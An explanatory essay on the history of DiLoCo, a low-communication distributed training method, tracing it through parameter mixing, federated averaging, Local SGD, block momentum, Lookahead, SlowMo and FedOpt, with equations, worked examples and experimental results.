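# The origins of Arthur Douillard's DiLoCo in Local SGD and federated learning

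## Averaging separately trained models, from parameter mixing to FedAvg and Local SGD (2010–2019)

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a method for training one language model on several groups of chips that have only slow connections to each other. Each group, called a worker, trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps with the AdamW optimizer. The workers then average their changes, and a second optimizer, with Nesterov momentum, applies that average to a shared model. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) present the method as a variant of federated averaging, which researchers at Google devised for mobile phones in 2016. The practice of training models separately and then averaging them is older than federated averaging.

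### Training on one machine and on many

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, a measure of its error. The basic method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the machine draws a small batch of training examples and computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the parameters θ slightly in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Because a batch is a sample of the data, g is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset.

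Momentum smooths out some of the noise. The optimizer keeps a running sum of past gradients, u ← βu + g, and steps along u instead of g. With β = 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to a step ten times as long, while components that change sign from batch to batch mostly cancel. (Nesterov momentum adds a look-ahead correction to this.)

AdamW also adapts the step to each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

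m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← (1 − ηζ)θ − ηm/√v

The factor (1 − ηζ) applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero. Common versions of Adam, the older optimizer, added the decay to the gradient, where the division by √v distorted it. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) applied the decay directly to the parameters instead, which is the only difference between Adam and AdamW.

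The standard way to train a model on many machines is synchronous data-parallel training. Every worker holds the same parameters and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients and all take the same step. People trust this method because it is mathematically equivalent to training on one machine with a bigger batch. But at every step the workers must exchange gradients with as many entries as the model has parameters, and none can continue until the slowest has finished.

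A model with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, produces 16 gigabits of gradients per step. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16 seconds, whereas *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) assumes in its simulations that a model of that size needs only 0.1 seconds of computing per step. In simulations in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), data-parallel training needs about 100 gigabits per second for a billion parameters and 300 for a hundred billion to keep the chips busy 95% of the time.

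The obvious remedy is to exchange less often, but the workers' copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, so they have to average different models.

### Parameter mixing

In *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*, McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010) studied this for a much simpler model, a linear classifier for language tasks such as parsing. The perceptron goes through its training examples one at a time. When it gets one wrong, it adds the features of the right answer to its weights and subtracts those of the wrong answer.

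An earlier method, parameter mixing, cuts the data into shards, trains a separate model on each until it converges, and averages the weights once. McDonald and colleagues proved that this can fail for the perceptron. Their counterexample splits four training examples evenly between two shards. Each model correctly classifies the two examples it was trained on, and there are weights that classify all four correctly, but no weighted average of the two models does.

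They fixed this by averaging repeatedly. After each worker makes a single pass over its shard, the system averages the weights and sends the result back to every worker as the starting point for the next pass. This "iterative parameter mixing" provably finds weights that separate the training data whenever such weights exist.

They tested it on finding names of people, organizations and places in text, with 14,041 training sentences split into ten shards, so each worker went through about 1,400 sentences between exchanges. Training on all the data in sequence gave an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) of 85.8, while mixing once gave 81.5 and iterative mixing 87.9. The advantage of iterative mixing disappeared with the averaged perceptron, a variant that already averages its own weights over time, where iterative mixing scored 88.1 and sequential training 88.2. Adding workers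 helped only up to roughly 25 to 50 shards, beyond which training began to take longer again.

The same year, Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues analyzed the opposite extreme, one-shot averaging, in *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In this method, each machine runs SGD alone and the models are averaged once, at the end. They showed that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, averaging reduces the error from random differences between machines, but not the error that all machines share because they haven't trained for long enough.

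### FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, took repeated averaging to phones. Users' photos and typed text stay on the device, and only model updates travel. The authors expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and phones that would take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, a few times a day at most. Computing on the phone was nearly free by comparison, so they set out to spend computation and save rounds. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, goes like this:

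1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients (the phones) and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen client runs SGD on its own data for E epochs, or full passes, in batches of B examples.
3. It sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages them, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples.

A client with n examples takes H = E·n/B inner steps per round, so H varies from client to client. If every client takes a single step on all its data, the weighted average of the models equals one gradient step on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues called this special case FedSGD and used it as their baseline. FedAvg repeats the local step before averaging.

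The table gives the rounds each method needed to reach a fixed accuracy, at the best FedAvg setting reported for each task.

| Task and distribution of the data | FedSGD | FedAvg | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, shuffled | 626 | 18 | 35× |
| Handwritten digits, about two digits per client | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
| Shakespeare, next character, shuffled | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
| Shakespeare, one client per role | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
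| Social-media posts, next word, by author | 820 | 35 | 23× |

Much of the gain came from taking many small steps per round instead of one big one. On the shuffled digits, a single local epoch in batches of ten already cut the rounds from 626 to 34, even though each chosen client still went through its examples only once per round, as in FedSGD.

Uneven data made the results erratic. When most clients held images of only two digits, some settings were slower than the baseline, and the worst took 1,000 rounds compared with the baseline's 483. Splitting the Shakespeare data by role helped, and McMahan and colleagues guessed that this was because a few roles have a lot of text. Training on Shakespeare could also stall or diverge when clients trained locally for very long.

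Averaging two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one, because a network's loss is not convex. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small digit-recognition networks. They trained each network in a pair for 240 steps on its own 600 examples, then mixed the two in varying proportions. The mixtures were bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the plain average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets the condition of a shared start because every client begins each round from the same model. The experiment is small, and it doesn't establish how far two networks can move apart before averaging stops working.

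### Local SGD and how rarely workers can synchronize

The same scheme is useful in data centers when links are slow, even though privacy isn't a concern there. In this setting it is called Local SGD. Each of k workers takes H steps of SGD, then they average their parameters with equal weights and repeat. Practitioners had evidence that this worked, but whether k workers were k times as fast as one was still an open theoretical question. Convexity alone guarantees only that the averaged model's loss is no higher than the workers' average loss.

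Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved the speedup under these assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and strongly convex, a bowl that curves upward by at least some amount μ everywhere.
- The gradients have bounded variance and a bounded average squared size, G².
- All workers sample from the same data.
- The learning rate shrinks over time in a prescribed way.

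If each worker takes T steps with batches of b examples, and H is at most of order √(T/(kb)), the expected excess loss is of order G²/(μbkT), the same rate as for data-parallel SGD.

The square root comes from limiting how far the workers drift apart between exchanges. In that time a worker takes at most H steps, each of length about ηG, so it can end up about ηGH away from the others. Stich bounds the average squared distance between the workers and their mean by 4η²G²H². Since η shrinks roughly as 1/T, this distance adds an error of order H²/T². The ordinary noise of SGD already contributes an error of order 1/(kbT), and the error from drift stays below that as long as H is at most about √(T/(kb)).

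With four workers, a million steps each and a batch size of one, that allows an H on the order of 500, so the workers would communicate about 2,000 times instead of the million times data-parallel training needs. These estimates leave out constants that could be large. The analysis also assumes a convex loss, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. For non-convex losses, Stich cites a result by Yu and others that permits only H of order T^(1/4)/k^(3/4), which is about 11 in the same example.

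Spiridonoff (2021) reports in *Communication-efficient SGD* that a series of later papers reduced the number of exchanges required in the convex case from order √T to roughly the number of workers, times logarithmic factors. Stich's √T requirement was therefore due more to the proof than to the method.

Researchers credit different papers with introducing the idea. Douillard and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, McMahan's paper contains the first instance of Local SGD. Wang, Tantia and colleagues (2019), who add momentum to Local SGD in *SLOWMO*, trace periodic parameter averaging back to at least McDonald's 2010 paper. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, credit Zinkevich, though Zinkevich's algorithm averages only once.

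The earlier date looks right, because iterative parameter mixing already has the complete loop of local training, averaging and restarting from the average. McMahan and colleagues cite McDonald for it, along with work by Povey and others on speech-recognition networks. They claim only the adaptation to phones as their own, with many clients and with data that is uneven and differs from user to user.

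### Worker drift

The distance that Stich bounds is one form of what federated learning calls client drift, here called worker drift. During a round, the workers move away from each other and from where joint training would have taken them. More inner steps increase the drift even when the workers have identical data, because each worker follows its own random batches. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, including Douillard, 2025) gives the best known convergence rate for convex losses. For a fixed total number of steps, the rate includes a drift term that grows as the cube root of H and vanishes when there is no gradient noise.

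Differences in the workers' data cause a second kind of drift, which occurs even without noise. Suppose two workers share one parameter θ. The first has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and the second has 4.5(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The average of the two losses is lowest at 0.9, because the second curve is steeper. With a learning rate of 0.1, training settles at 0.9 if the workers average their parameters after every step, but at about 0.61 if they average every ten steps. If they train to convergence in every round, they reach 0 and 1 each time, so the average stays at 0.5.

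Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, describe the same mechanism, in which the average moves toward the mean of the workers' separate optima, which is generally not the optimum of the joint loss. A smaller learning rate reduces the error but slows training. They also prove that FedAvg cannot avoid this slowdown in the worst case. On some μ-strongly convex problems, its error after R rounds is still at least of order D²/(μR²), where D measures how much the workers' gradients differ, even with exact gradients and every client taking part. The worst case need not occur in practice, and the Shakespeare result shows that a natural split of real data can do no harm.

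### The average as a gradient step

So far the exchange itself has been a plain average. Reddi and colleagues rewrite it in a way that opens it up to change. Let θ be the shared parameters at the start of a round and θ₁, …, θₖ the workers' parameters at its end. Then

new θ = (1/k) Σ θᵢ = θ − (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ) = θ − P

where P, the old parameters minus the average of the new ones, is the pseudo-gradient. DiLoCo's paper calls it the outer gradient. The algebra is trivial, but the right-hand side has exactly the form of an SGD step, with P in place of the gradient and a learning rate of 1.

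If each worker takes a single SGD step, P is the true average gradient multiplied by the inner learning rate η. With more steps, P is η times a sum of gradients, most of which the workers computed at points away from θ. Drift determines how much P differs from a real gradient at θ.

Once the average has this form, the learning rate need not be 1. The server can take a longer or shorter step, θ ← θ − αP, or pass P to any optimizer that accepts a gradient, including one with momentum. In the example with two fully trained workers, however, P is zero at 0.5, so the model stays at that wrong point whatever the value of α. Reddi and colleagues likewise find that well-chosen inner and outer learning rates reduce the effect of differing data without removing it.

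## Adding momentum to the averaged update (2016–2021)

In 2016, speech researchers at Microsoft fed the averaged update to an optimizer with momentum, four years before Reddi and colleagues described the general form of this method. In 2019, researchers studying single-machine optimizers and researchers studying federated learning published their own versions without citing the speech work.

### Block momentum in speech recognition

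*Scalable Training of Deep Learning Machines by Incremental Block Training* (Chen and Huo, 2016) introduced blockwise model-update filtering (BMUF) because plain averaging made a speech recognizer less accurate as more workers trained it. In BMUF, workers train and average as in Local SGD, except that each worker uses SGD with momentum and makes one pass through its own small portion of the data. The system then treats the averaged change, with its sign reversed, as a gradient and applies momentum to it.

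BMUF tracks two sets of parameters, a stored global model φ and the model θ that it broadcasts to the workers. With P as the pseudo-gradient at θ, each round ends with two updates:

Δ ← βΔ − αP
φ ← φ + Δ

Chen and Huo call α the block learning rate and β the block momentum. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives plain averaging. The classical variant broadcasts the stored model, θ ← φ. The Nesterov variant broadcasts θ ← φ + βΔ, which adds the part of the last move that momentum will repeat. The workers then start from the point the model would reach through momentum alone, and their changes can correct any overshoot.

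DiLoCo's outer update uses only one set of parameters, but BMUF's broadcast model follows the same rule exactly as long as α and β are constant. To see this, write Δ = −αu, so that θ = φ − αβu, and mark the values after the round with a prime:

u′ = βu + P
φ′ = φ − αu′ = θ + αβu − αu′ = θ − αP
θ′ = φ′ − αβu′ = θ − α(βu′ + P)

The first and last lines are the outer Nesterov update in the form that *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives for a family of methods that includes DiLoCo. The only difference is that BMUF returns φ instead of θ at the end of training.

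### A worked example

Suppose the shared model has a single parameter, currently 10, and two workers end the round at 8 and 9. Their average is 8.5, so P = 1.5. FedAvg moves the parameter to 8.5. An outer learning rate of 0.5 without momentum moves it half as far, to 9.25.

With Nesterov momentum at α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the settings DiLoCo later used, u is 1.5 in the first round. The step is 0.7 × (0.9 × 1.5 + 1.5) = 1.995, which moves the parameter to about 8.0, slightly past the workers' average. If P stays at 1.5, u grows to 2.85 in the second round and the step to about 2.8. The step reaches 7.2 by the tenth round and approaches αP/(1 − β), which is 7P, or 10.5, with these settings.

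In practice, P changes as the model moves. If P alternated between 1.5 and −1.5 each round, the steps would settle at only about 1.03 times P. Outer momentum therefore amplifies changes that the workers repeat from round to round and leaves the rest at about their original size.

### Making up for the averaging

Chen and Huo used this amplification to explain why plain averaging fails and to choose α and β. When k workers average their models, each batch of data affects only one of the k models, so averaging divides its effect on the shared model by k. Raising the inner learning rate k-fold would restore the effect, but it would also make each worker's training noisier. Momentum restores it over several rounds instead. A change that enters the outer optimizer once contributes α(1 + β + β² + …) = α/(1 − β) times its size in the end. Chen and Huo therefore choose α and β so that

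α / (k(1 − β)) = C, with C slightly above 1.

At C = 1, each batch has about as much influence as it would in single-machine training. They kept α at 1 and raised β with the number of workers, from 0.9 for 8 workers to 0.94 for 16, 0.97 for 32 and 0.986 for 64. Microsoft Research's *Enabling linear acceleration and lossless performance for large-scale deep learning training*, a later explanation of the method, notes that the calculation assumes the workers' average change stays about the same from round to round.

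The larger of two tests used 1,860 hours of recorded telephone conversations and a network with 63 million parameters. Each worker processed about 22.5 minutes of speech between exchanges. All methods started from the same partly trained model and made the same number of passes through the data, with a learning rate tuned for each setup. Training with ordinary SGD on one GPU gave a word error rate of 14.0% on the main test set. The table shows the error rates with more GPUs.

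| GPUs | Plain averaging | Classical block momentum | Nesterov block momentum | Speedup with Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% | 7.3× |
| 16 | 14.8% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 14.4× |
| 32 | 15.5% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 28.4× |
| 64 | not reported | not reported | 13.6% | 56.2× |

One pass through the data took about an hour and a half on 32 GPUs instead of 41 hours on one, and the resulting model was better than the single-GPU model. On this task, Nesterov momentum gave only slightly better results than classical momentum, but the model learned faster with it. On the smaller task, which used 309 hours of speech and recurrent networks, 16 GPUs with Nesterov momentum matched or beat the single GPU's error rate of 14.8%, while plain averaging gave 16.0% or 16.2%, depending on the training procedure.

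### Lookahead

A single machine can also alternate between H inner steps and one outer step, even with no other models to average with. *Lookahead Optimizer* (Zhang, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) did this to make training more stable. The method starts from "slow weights" θ and runs any ordinary optimizer for H steps to get "fast weights". It then moves the slow weights part of the way toward the fast ones, θ ← θ − αP, and restarts from there. Lookahead is the case of one worker with α below 1 and β = 0. Its default settings on ImageNet, a large image-recognition task, were H = 5 and α = 0.5, the half step of the worked example.

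The benefit comes from noise reduction. With a constant learning rate, SGD never quite settles but keeps jittering around the minimum. Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of this jitter for a quadratic loss. In a direction where one inner step multiplies the expected distance to the minimum by r, the ratio of Lookahead's variance to that of SGD simplifies to

α(1 + rᴴ) / (α(1 + rᴴ) + 2(1 − α)).

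For α = 0.5 and r between 0 and 1, this lies between a third and a half. But progress is slower, because each round multiplies the expected distance by 1 − α + αrᴴ instead of rᴴ. Lookahead helps when the inner learning rate is high enough for noise to be the bigger problem, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is normal in neural-network training.

Their results fit that account. On ImageNet, an image classifier trained for 50 epochs on a shortened schedule reached 75.13% accuracy with Lookahead around SGD, compared with 74.43% for SGD alone. For a small recurrent language model, putting Lookahead around Adam reduced test perplexity from 59.33 to 57.72. Lookahead sped up early training of a translation transformer, but the final scores were about the same.

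BMUF lengthens the outer step, while Lookahead shortens it. With BMUF's settings for 32 workers, a persistent change builds up to about 33 times P, whereas Lookahead halves it. This makes sense because averaging over 32 workers removes much of the noise but also most of each batch's influence, which momentum restores. Lookahead has only one worker, so nothing has reduced the noise before its outer step.

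### SlowMo

Wang and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and Carnegie Mellon University, brought block momentum to image recognition and translation. They name BMUF as their inspiration. Their framework, SlowMo, updates the shared model with classical momentum:

u ← βu + P/γ
θ ← θ − αγu

Here γ is the inner learning rate. SlowMo divides by γ when adding to the momentum u and multiplies by γ when taking the step, so that changes in the learning rate don't distort the accumulated momentum. With constant γ, SlowMo is the same as BMUF's classical variant. With β = 0, it becomes Lookahead if there is one worker, and Local SGD if there are several workers and α = 1. SlowMo's equations don't cover BMUF's Nesterov variant, which had done slightly better in speech recognition.

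One experiment is close in form to DiLoCo. Eight servers, each with eight GPUs, trained a transformer, the network used in today's language models, to translate English into German. Each server ran H = 12 steps of Adam on its own before the servers averaged their models. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, and the average time per inner step.

| Method | BLEU | Time per step |
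|---|---|---|
| Adam on each server, plain averaging | 26.62 | 503 ms |
| Adam on each server, SlowMo | 27.14 | 505 ms |
| Synchronous data-parallel Adam | 27.17 | 1,648 ms |

Outer momentum recovered almost all of the quality lost to infrequent averaging, and each step took less than a third as long as in synchronous training. It did less well on ImageNet, where it raised Local SGD's accuracy from 69.94% to 73.24%, compared with 76.00% for synchronous training.

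Twelve steps was also about the limit, since both the ImageNet and the translation models became significantly worse with more. SlowMo worked well at H = 48 when combined with stochastic gradient push, in which each worker also exchanges parameters with one other worker at every inner step. Those workers never trained in isolation, so the result is little evidence of how long isolated workers can train between exchanges.

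Wang and colleagues found that α = 1 worked best in all their experiments, with the best β usually between 0.4 and 0.8. On the translation task with Adam, values of β above 0.5 made the loss substantially worse at α = 1. BMUF's rule would have set β much higher. For the 32 workers that trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, it gives a β of about 0.97, but the best value was 0.7. The lower value probably worked better because Wang and colleagues had already multiplied the inner learning rate by the number of workers in that experiment, which also compensates for the averaging.

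They also proved the first convergence guarantees for BMUF and Lookahead on non-convex losses. Under their assumptions, k workers are about k times as fast as one once the number of rounds exceeds roughly k³H³. For 8 workers and H = 12, that is almost 900,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The proof doesn't explain why outer momentum helps, because the bound is tightest for plain averaging, where the error terms that depend on α and β vanish.

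### Momentum on a federated server

Outer momentum has another use in federated learning, where only a few clients take part in each round and their data may be very different from the full dataset. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) divided CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, among 100 simulated clients with 500 images each, and varied how unevenly the classes were spread. At the extreme, each client had little more than one class, so a round with five clients pulled the model toward only about half of the classes.

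Hsu and colleagues' method, FedAvgM, adds momentum on the server, with α fixed at 1. They used the Nesterov form and tried values of β up to 0.997. In the most skewed settings, accuracy rose from 30.1% with FedAvg to 76.9% with FedAvgM, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Momentum carries over client updates from earlier rounds, so the model moves in a direction that reflects more of the data than any one round does. FedAvgM was harder to tune than FedAvg. When few clients took part in each round, Hsu and colleagues had to combine a high β with a low inner learning rate to keep training from diverging.

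In *Faster On-Device Training Using New Federated Momentum Algorithm* (2020), Huo, Yang and colleagues also rewrote FedAvg's average as a gradient step. They proved that FedAvg converges on non-convex losses even though the pseudo-gradient is biased, and then added server momentum to accelerate it. The accelerated version is known as FedMom.

### FedOpt

Reddi and colleagues turned these separate methods into a template called FedOpt. It lets the user choose an inner optimizer, which the clients use, and an outer optimizer, which the server applies to P. Otherwise a round runs as in FedAvg.

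SGD in both slots gives FedAvg when α = 1, and adding momentum to the outer one gives FedAvgM. The new methods put adaptive optimizers on the server. FedAdam, for instance, keeps Adam's running averages m and v, now of P and P², and updates the shared model by

θ ← θ − αm/(√v + ε)

The constant ε limits how much the step adapts to each parameter. When ε is much larger than √v, every parameter has nearly the same learning rate and FedAdam behaves like server momentum. FedAdagrad replaces the running average v with a sum of all past squares, so its steps tend to get shorter as training goes on. In FedYogi, v can rise and fall as it does in FedAdam, but it falls more slowly when the pseudo-gradients become small.

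Adam uses P quite differently from momentum. If P stays at 1.5 in the worked example, m and √v both approach 1.5 and the step approaches α (for small ε). The step would also approach α if P stayed at 0.015. With an adaptive outer optimizer, the step therefore depends mainly on how consistently the workers moved a parameter in one direction, and much less on how far they moved it. This helps with parameters that rarely receive an update, such as those for uncommon words.

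Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on seven image and text tasks, with SGD as the inner optimizer. The adaptive methods helped most where updates were sparse. In next-word prediction on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, FedAvg reached an accuracy of about 20%, server momentum about 24%, and FedAdam and FedYogi about 25%. On CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes, server momentum and FedAdam both reached about 52%, compared with about 45% for FedAvg. All the methods performed similarly at recognizing handwritten characters and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Momentum alone thus gave most or all of the improvement over FedAvg on Stack Overflow and CIFAR-100, and Adam's advantage over momentum depended on the data.

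They also proved that the adaptive methods converge on non-convex losses. If all k clients take part, each taking H inner steps per round, and training lasts for enough rounds, the error after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√(kHT). More clients and more inner steps therefore both speed up training. Differences between the clients' data slow convergence, and the inner learning rate must be small enough to limit drift.

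### Adam inside the workers

FedOpt's template also allows Adam as the inner optimizer, but phones are badly suited to it. Adam needs many steps to build up useful running averages m and v. In a population of millions, a phone may take part only once, so it would start with empty averages and never use them again. Even when clients return, their averages come from different data. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that these averages can drift apart, and that synchronizing them doubles the communication. Putting Adam on the server avoids the problem, because the server takes part in every round and clients don't have to keep any optimizer state between rounds.

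In the translation experiment with stochastic gradient push, Wang and colleagues tested three ways of handling Adam's state, m and v, at the start of each round. Resetting both to zero gave a validation loss of 4.732, while keeping each worker's own values gave 2.106. Averaging the values across workers gave 2.101, but this small improvement required extra communication, so Wang and colleagues had each worker keep its own. This works in a data center, where the same machines take part in every round.

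*Parallelizing Adam Optimizer with Blockwise Model-Update Filtering* (Chen, Ding and Huo, 2020), from Microsoft's speech group, introduced BMUF-Adam, which uses Adam as the inner optimizer and Nesterov block momentum as the outer optimizer. At the end of each round, the system averages Adam's m and v as well as the parameters. The outer momentum then moves the model further, to a point that the averaged m and v no longer fit. With k = 64 workers, H = 8 and β = 1 − 1/k, this extra movement is equivalent to roughly 500 batches of training. BMUF-Adam corrects for it by estimating what m and v would be if Adam had processed those batches too.

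On Microsoft's text-recognition task, averaging without the correction lost more accuracy as the number of workers grew. Microsoft Research reported that with the correction, training sped up almost linearly to 64 workers with little loss of accuracy, and that results were similar with up to 32 workers on 6,000 hours of speech. So by 2020, Microsoft was using Adam inside the workers and Nesterov momentum outside them, though its workers exchanged updates far more often than DiLoCo's do. That year, Huo and colleagues mentioned AdamW, which DiLoCo later used, as a possible inner optimizer for federated averaging, but they considered only SGD in their own paper.

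## What DiLoCo combined and what it added (2023)

Two years before DiLoCo, *Trade-offs of Local SGD at Scale* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and colleagues, 2021) gave little reason to think that workers could train alone for hundreds of steps. The study used more than 47,000 GPU hours to train image classifiers on ImageNet. Its accuracy tests used 8 to 64 GPUs as workers, with H = 2, 4 or 8 local steps between exchanges. Each worker ran SGD with Nesterov momentum, and each exchange was a plain average of the workers' parameters.

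With 32 or 64 workers on a 10-gigabit network, exchanging every four steps made training about 1.75 times as fast as synchronous training, and exchanging every eight steps made it about twice as fast. But accuracy fell as the number of workers (k) or the number of steps between exchanges (H) rose. The loss depended mainly on the product of k and H, so doubling H reduced accuracy about as much as doubling k. Synchronous training did not lose accuracy as workers were added.

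Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was post-local SGD, from *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018), which trains synchronously at first and switches to Local SGD later. Delaying the switch improved accuracy but saved less communication. The second was SlowMo's outer momentum, which improved accuracy in every comparison but didn't fully match synchronous training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, post-local SGD beat synchronous training, so the accuracy problem seemed to come with scale.

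### The algorithm

DiLoCo starts from a model θ, k workers and k shards of data, one per worker. Each round has four steps:

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters θ.
2. It draws a batch from its own shard, computes the gradient and takes an AdamW step on its copy. It repeats this H = 500 times without communicating.
3. Each worker sends the difference between its starting and final parameters. The average of these differences is the pseudo-gradient P.
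4. The outer optimizer updates its momentum, u ← 0.9u + P, and then the shared model, θ ← θ − 0.7(0.9u + P).

The average in the third step gives every worker equal weight when the shards have the same mix of data. For non-i.i.d. shards, Douillard and colleagues weight each worker by the number of examples in its shard, as FedAvg does, because the shards can differ greatly in size.

Each worker keeps its own AdamW averages m and v from round to round. Synchronizing them as well tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement. Wang and colleagues had also kept Adam's averages local in SlowMo.

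The pseudocode in the DiLoCo paper cites Reddi and colleagues and still labels its two optimizers "ClientOpt" and "ServerOpt". These are FedOpt's names, where the first optimizer ran on the phones and the second on the server.

Douillard and colleagues point out that their algorithm contains several older methods:

- With plain SGD as the outer optimizer, the outer step is FedAvg's, exactly so when α = 1.
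- If there is also only one round, the method reduces to model souping, which trains several copies of a model separately and averages them once at the end.
- With H = 1 and SGD inside, it is ordinary large-batch data-parallel training. Keeping Nesterov momentum outside then gives data-parallel SGD with Nesterov momentum and a learning rate of αη, where η is the inner learning rate.

### The main experiment

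The main experiment trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. Douillard and colleagues first trained the model synchronously for 24,000 steps. Eight DiLoCo workers then continued training for 128 rounds of 500 steps, or 64,000 steps each. To make the shards non-i.i.d., the researchers clustered the training text using a pretrained model's internal features, so that each worker trained on a different kind of text.

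Each worker used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it processed about 34 billion tokens in its 64,000 steps, and the eight workers together processed about 268 billion. The table compares DiLoCo with standard training. The figures for compute, tokens and time cover only the training after the first 24,000 steps, and the times exclude communication.

| Method | Compute | Tokens | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
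|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 34 billion | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Synchronous training, 8× batch size | 8× | 268 billion | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 268 billion | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× as many steps | 8× | 268 billion | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

The fairest comparison is with synchronous training at eight times the batch size, which used the same compute, data and number of steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity about 2% lower with 500 times fewer exchanges. *SNOO* (2025), a later paper on outer optimizers, calls this result unexpected and says it sets DiLoCo apart from other Local SGD methods, which usually learn less per token than their non-distributed counterparts.

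DiLoCo's 2% lead is less certain than its saving in communication. Douillard and colleagues searched over the settings of the outer optimizer but list only one inner learning rate, 0.0004. Larger batches often work better with higher learning rates, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues raised theirs in proportion to the batch size. Tuning the synchronous baseline separately might have eliminated DiLoCo's lead. In the abstract, Douillard and colleagues claim only that DiLoCo performs as well as synchronous training, which is the safer conclusion.

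In the last row of the table, a single worker with eight times as many steps trained a better model than DiLoCo did on the same amount of data, but needed eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues attribute DiLoCo's lower data efficiency to its outer updates, which in effect use too large a batch.

### What happened when they changed the parts

**The outer optimizer.** With AdamW as the inner optimizer, Douillard and colleagues compared plain SGD, classical momentum, Nesterov momentum and Adam as outer optimizers, tuning each. Nesterov did best, while plain SGD and Adam did poorly. Adam was unstable until they raised its constant ε to 0.1, which brings it closer to ordinary momentum. Reddi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Adam on the server matched or beat momentum on most tasks. DiLoCo adopted FedOpt's template but not the adaptive outer optimizers that were the FedOpt paper's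 main subject. Douillard and colleagues guess that Nesterov's look-ahead correction is especially useful when P covers hundreds of steps, but they did not test this separately.

**Time between exchanges.** DiLoCo tested values of H, the number of local steps between exchanges, from 50 to 2,000. Perplexity generally got worse as H rose, but slowly. At H = 1,000 it was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. In SlowMo's experiments, workers that trained in isolation for more than 12 steps already did significantly worse.

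When DiLoCo ran from random parameters for all 88,000 steps, its final perplexity was only about 0.1 worse than with the usual synchronous start. Douillard and colleagues say this contradicts earlier findings on post-local SGD. The comparison slightly favors the run from scratch, however, because it used eight workers from the beginning. By a simple count of steps, it used about 31% more compute than the standard run.

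With non-i.i.d. shards, DiLoCo's perplexity was 15.18 with 4 workers, 15.02 with 8, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Going from 8 workers to 64 improved perplexity by only 0.06 and used eight times the compute and data.

DiLoCo's test of adding workers was easier than the one Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues ran on ImageNet. Each DiLoCo worker took the same number of steps regardless of how many workers there were, so adding workers increased the total amount of training data. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues fixed total training at 90 passes through ImageNet, so each worker took fewer steps as more were added. The DiLoCo paper includes no synchronous baseline trained on the same total amount of data as its 64 workers.

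**Differences in the data.** Eight workers learned faster early on with random shards than with clustered ones, but the final results were about the same (15.08 and 15.02, respectively). To see why drift did so little damage, Douillard and colleagues measured how closely the workers' changes pointed in the same direction. The changes became more alike as H grew, perhaps because the random noise of individual batches averages out over a long round. With clustered shards, the length of the averaged change fell roughly as 1/√k. This is how vectors of equal length behave when they are at right angles to each other, so the workers' changes probably had little in common, even though averaging them produced a good model.

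In another test, each worker's update had some chance of being lost before it reached the server. A worker whose update was lost continued training from its own parameters. When half the updates were lost and the shards were non-i.i.d., perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

DiLoCo also sped up training and improved final perplexity with a single worker (k = 1), which needs no communication. Douillard and colleagues compare this to Lookahead. But Lookahead's outer step shortens the worker's move, while DiLoCo's momentum lengthens moves that keep the same direction from round to round, by up to sevenfold. The result also doesn't fit well with BMUF's explanation that outer momentum makes up for averaging. A single worker has nothing to average, so outer momentum must have some other benefit as well.

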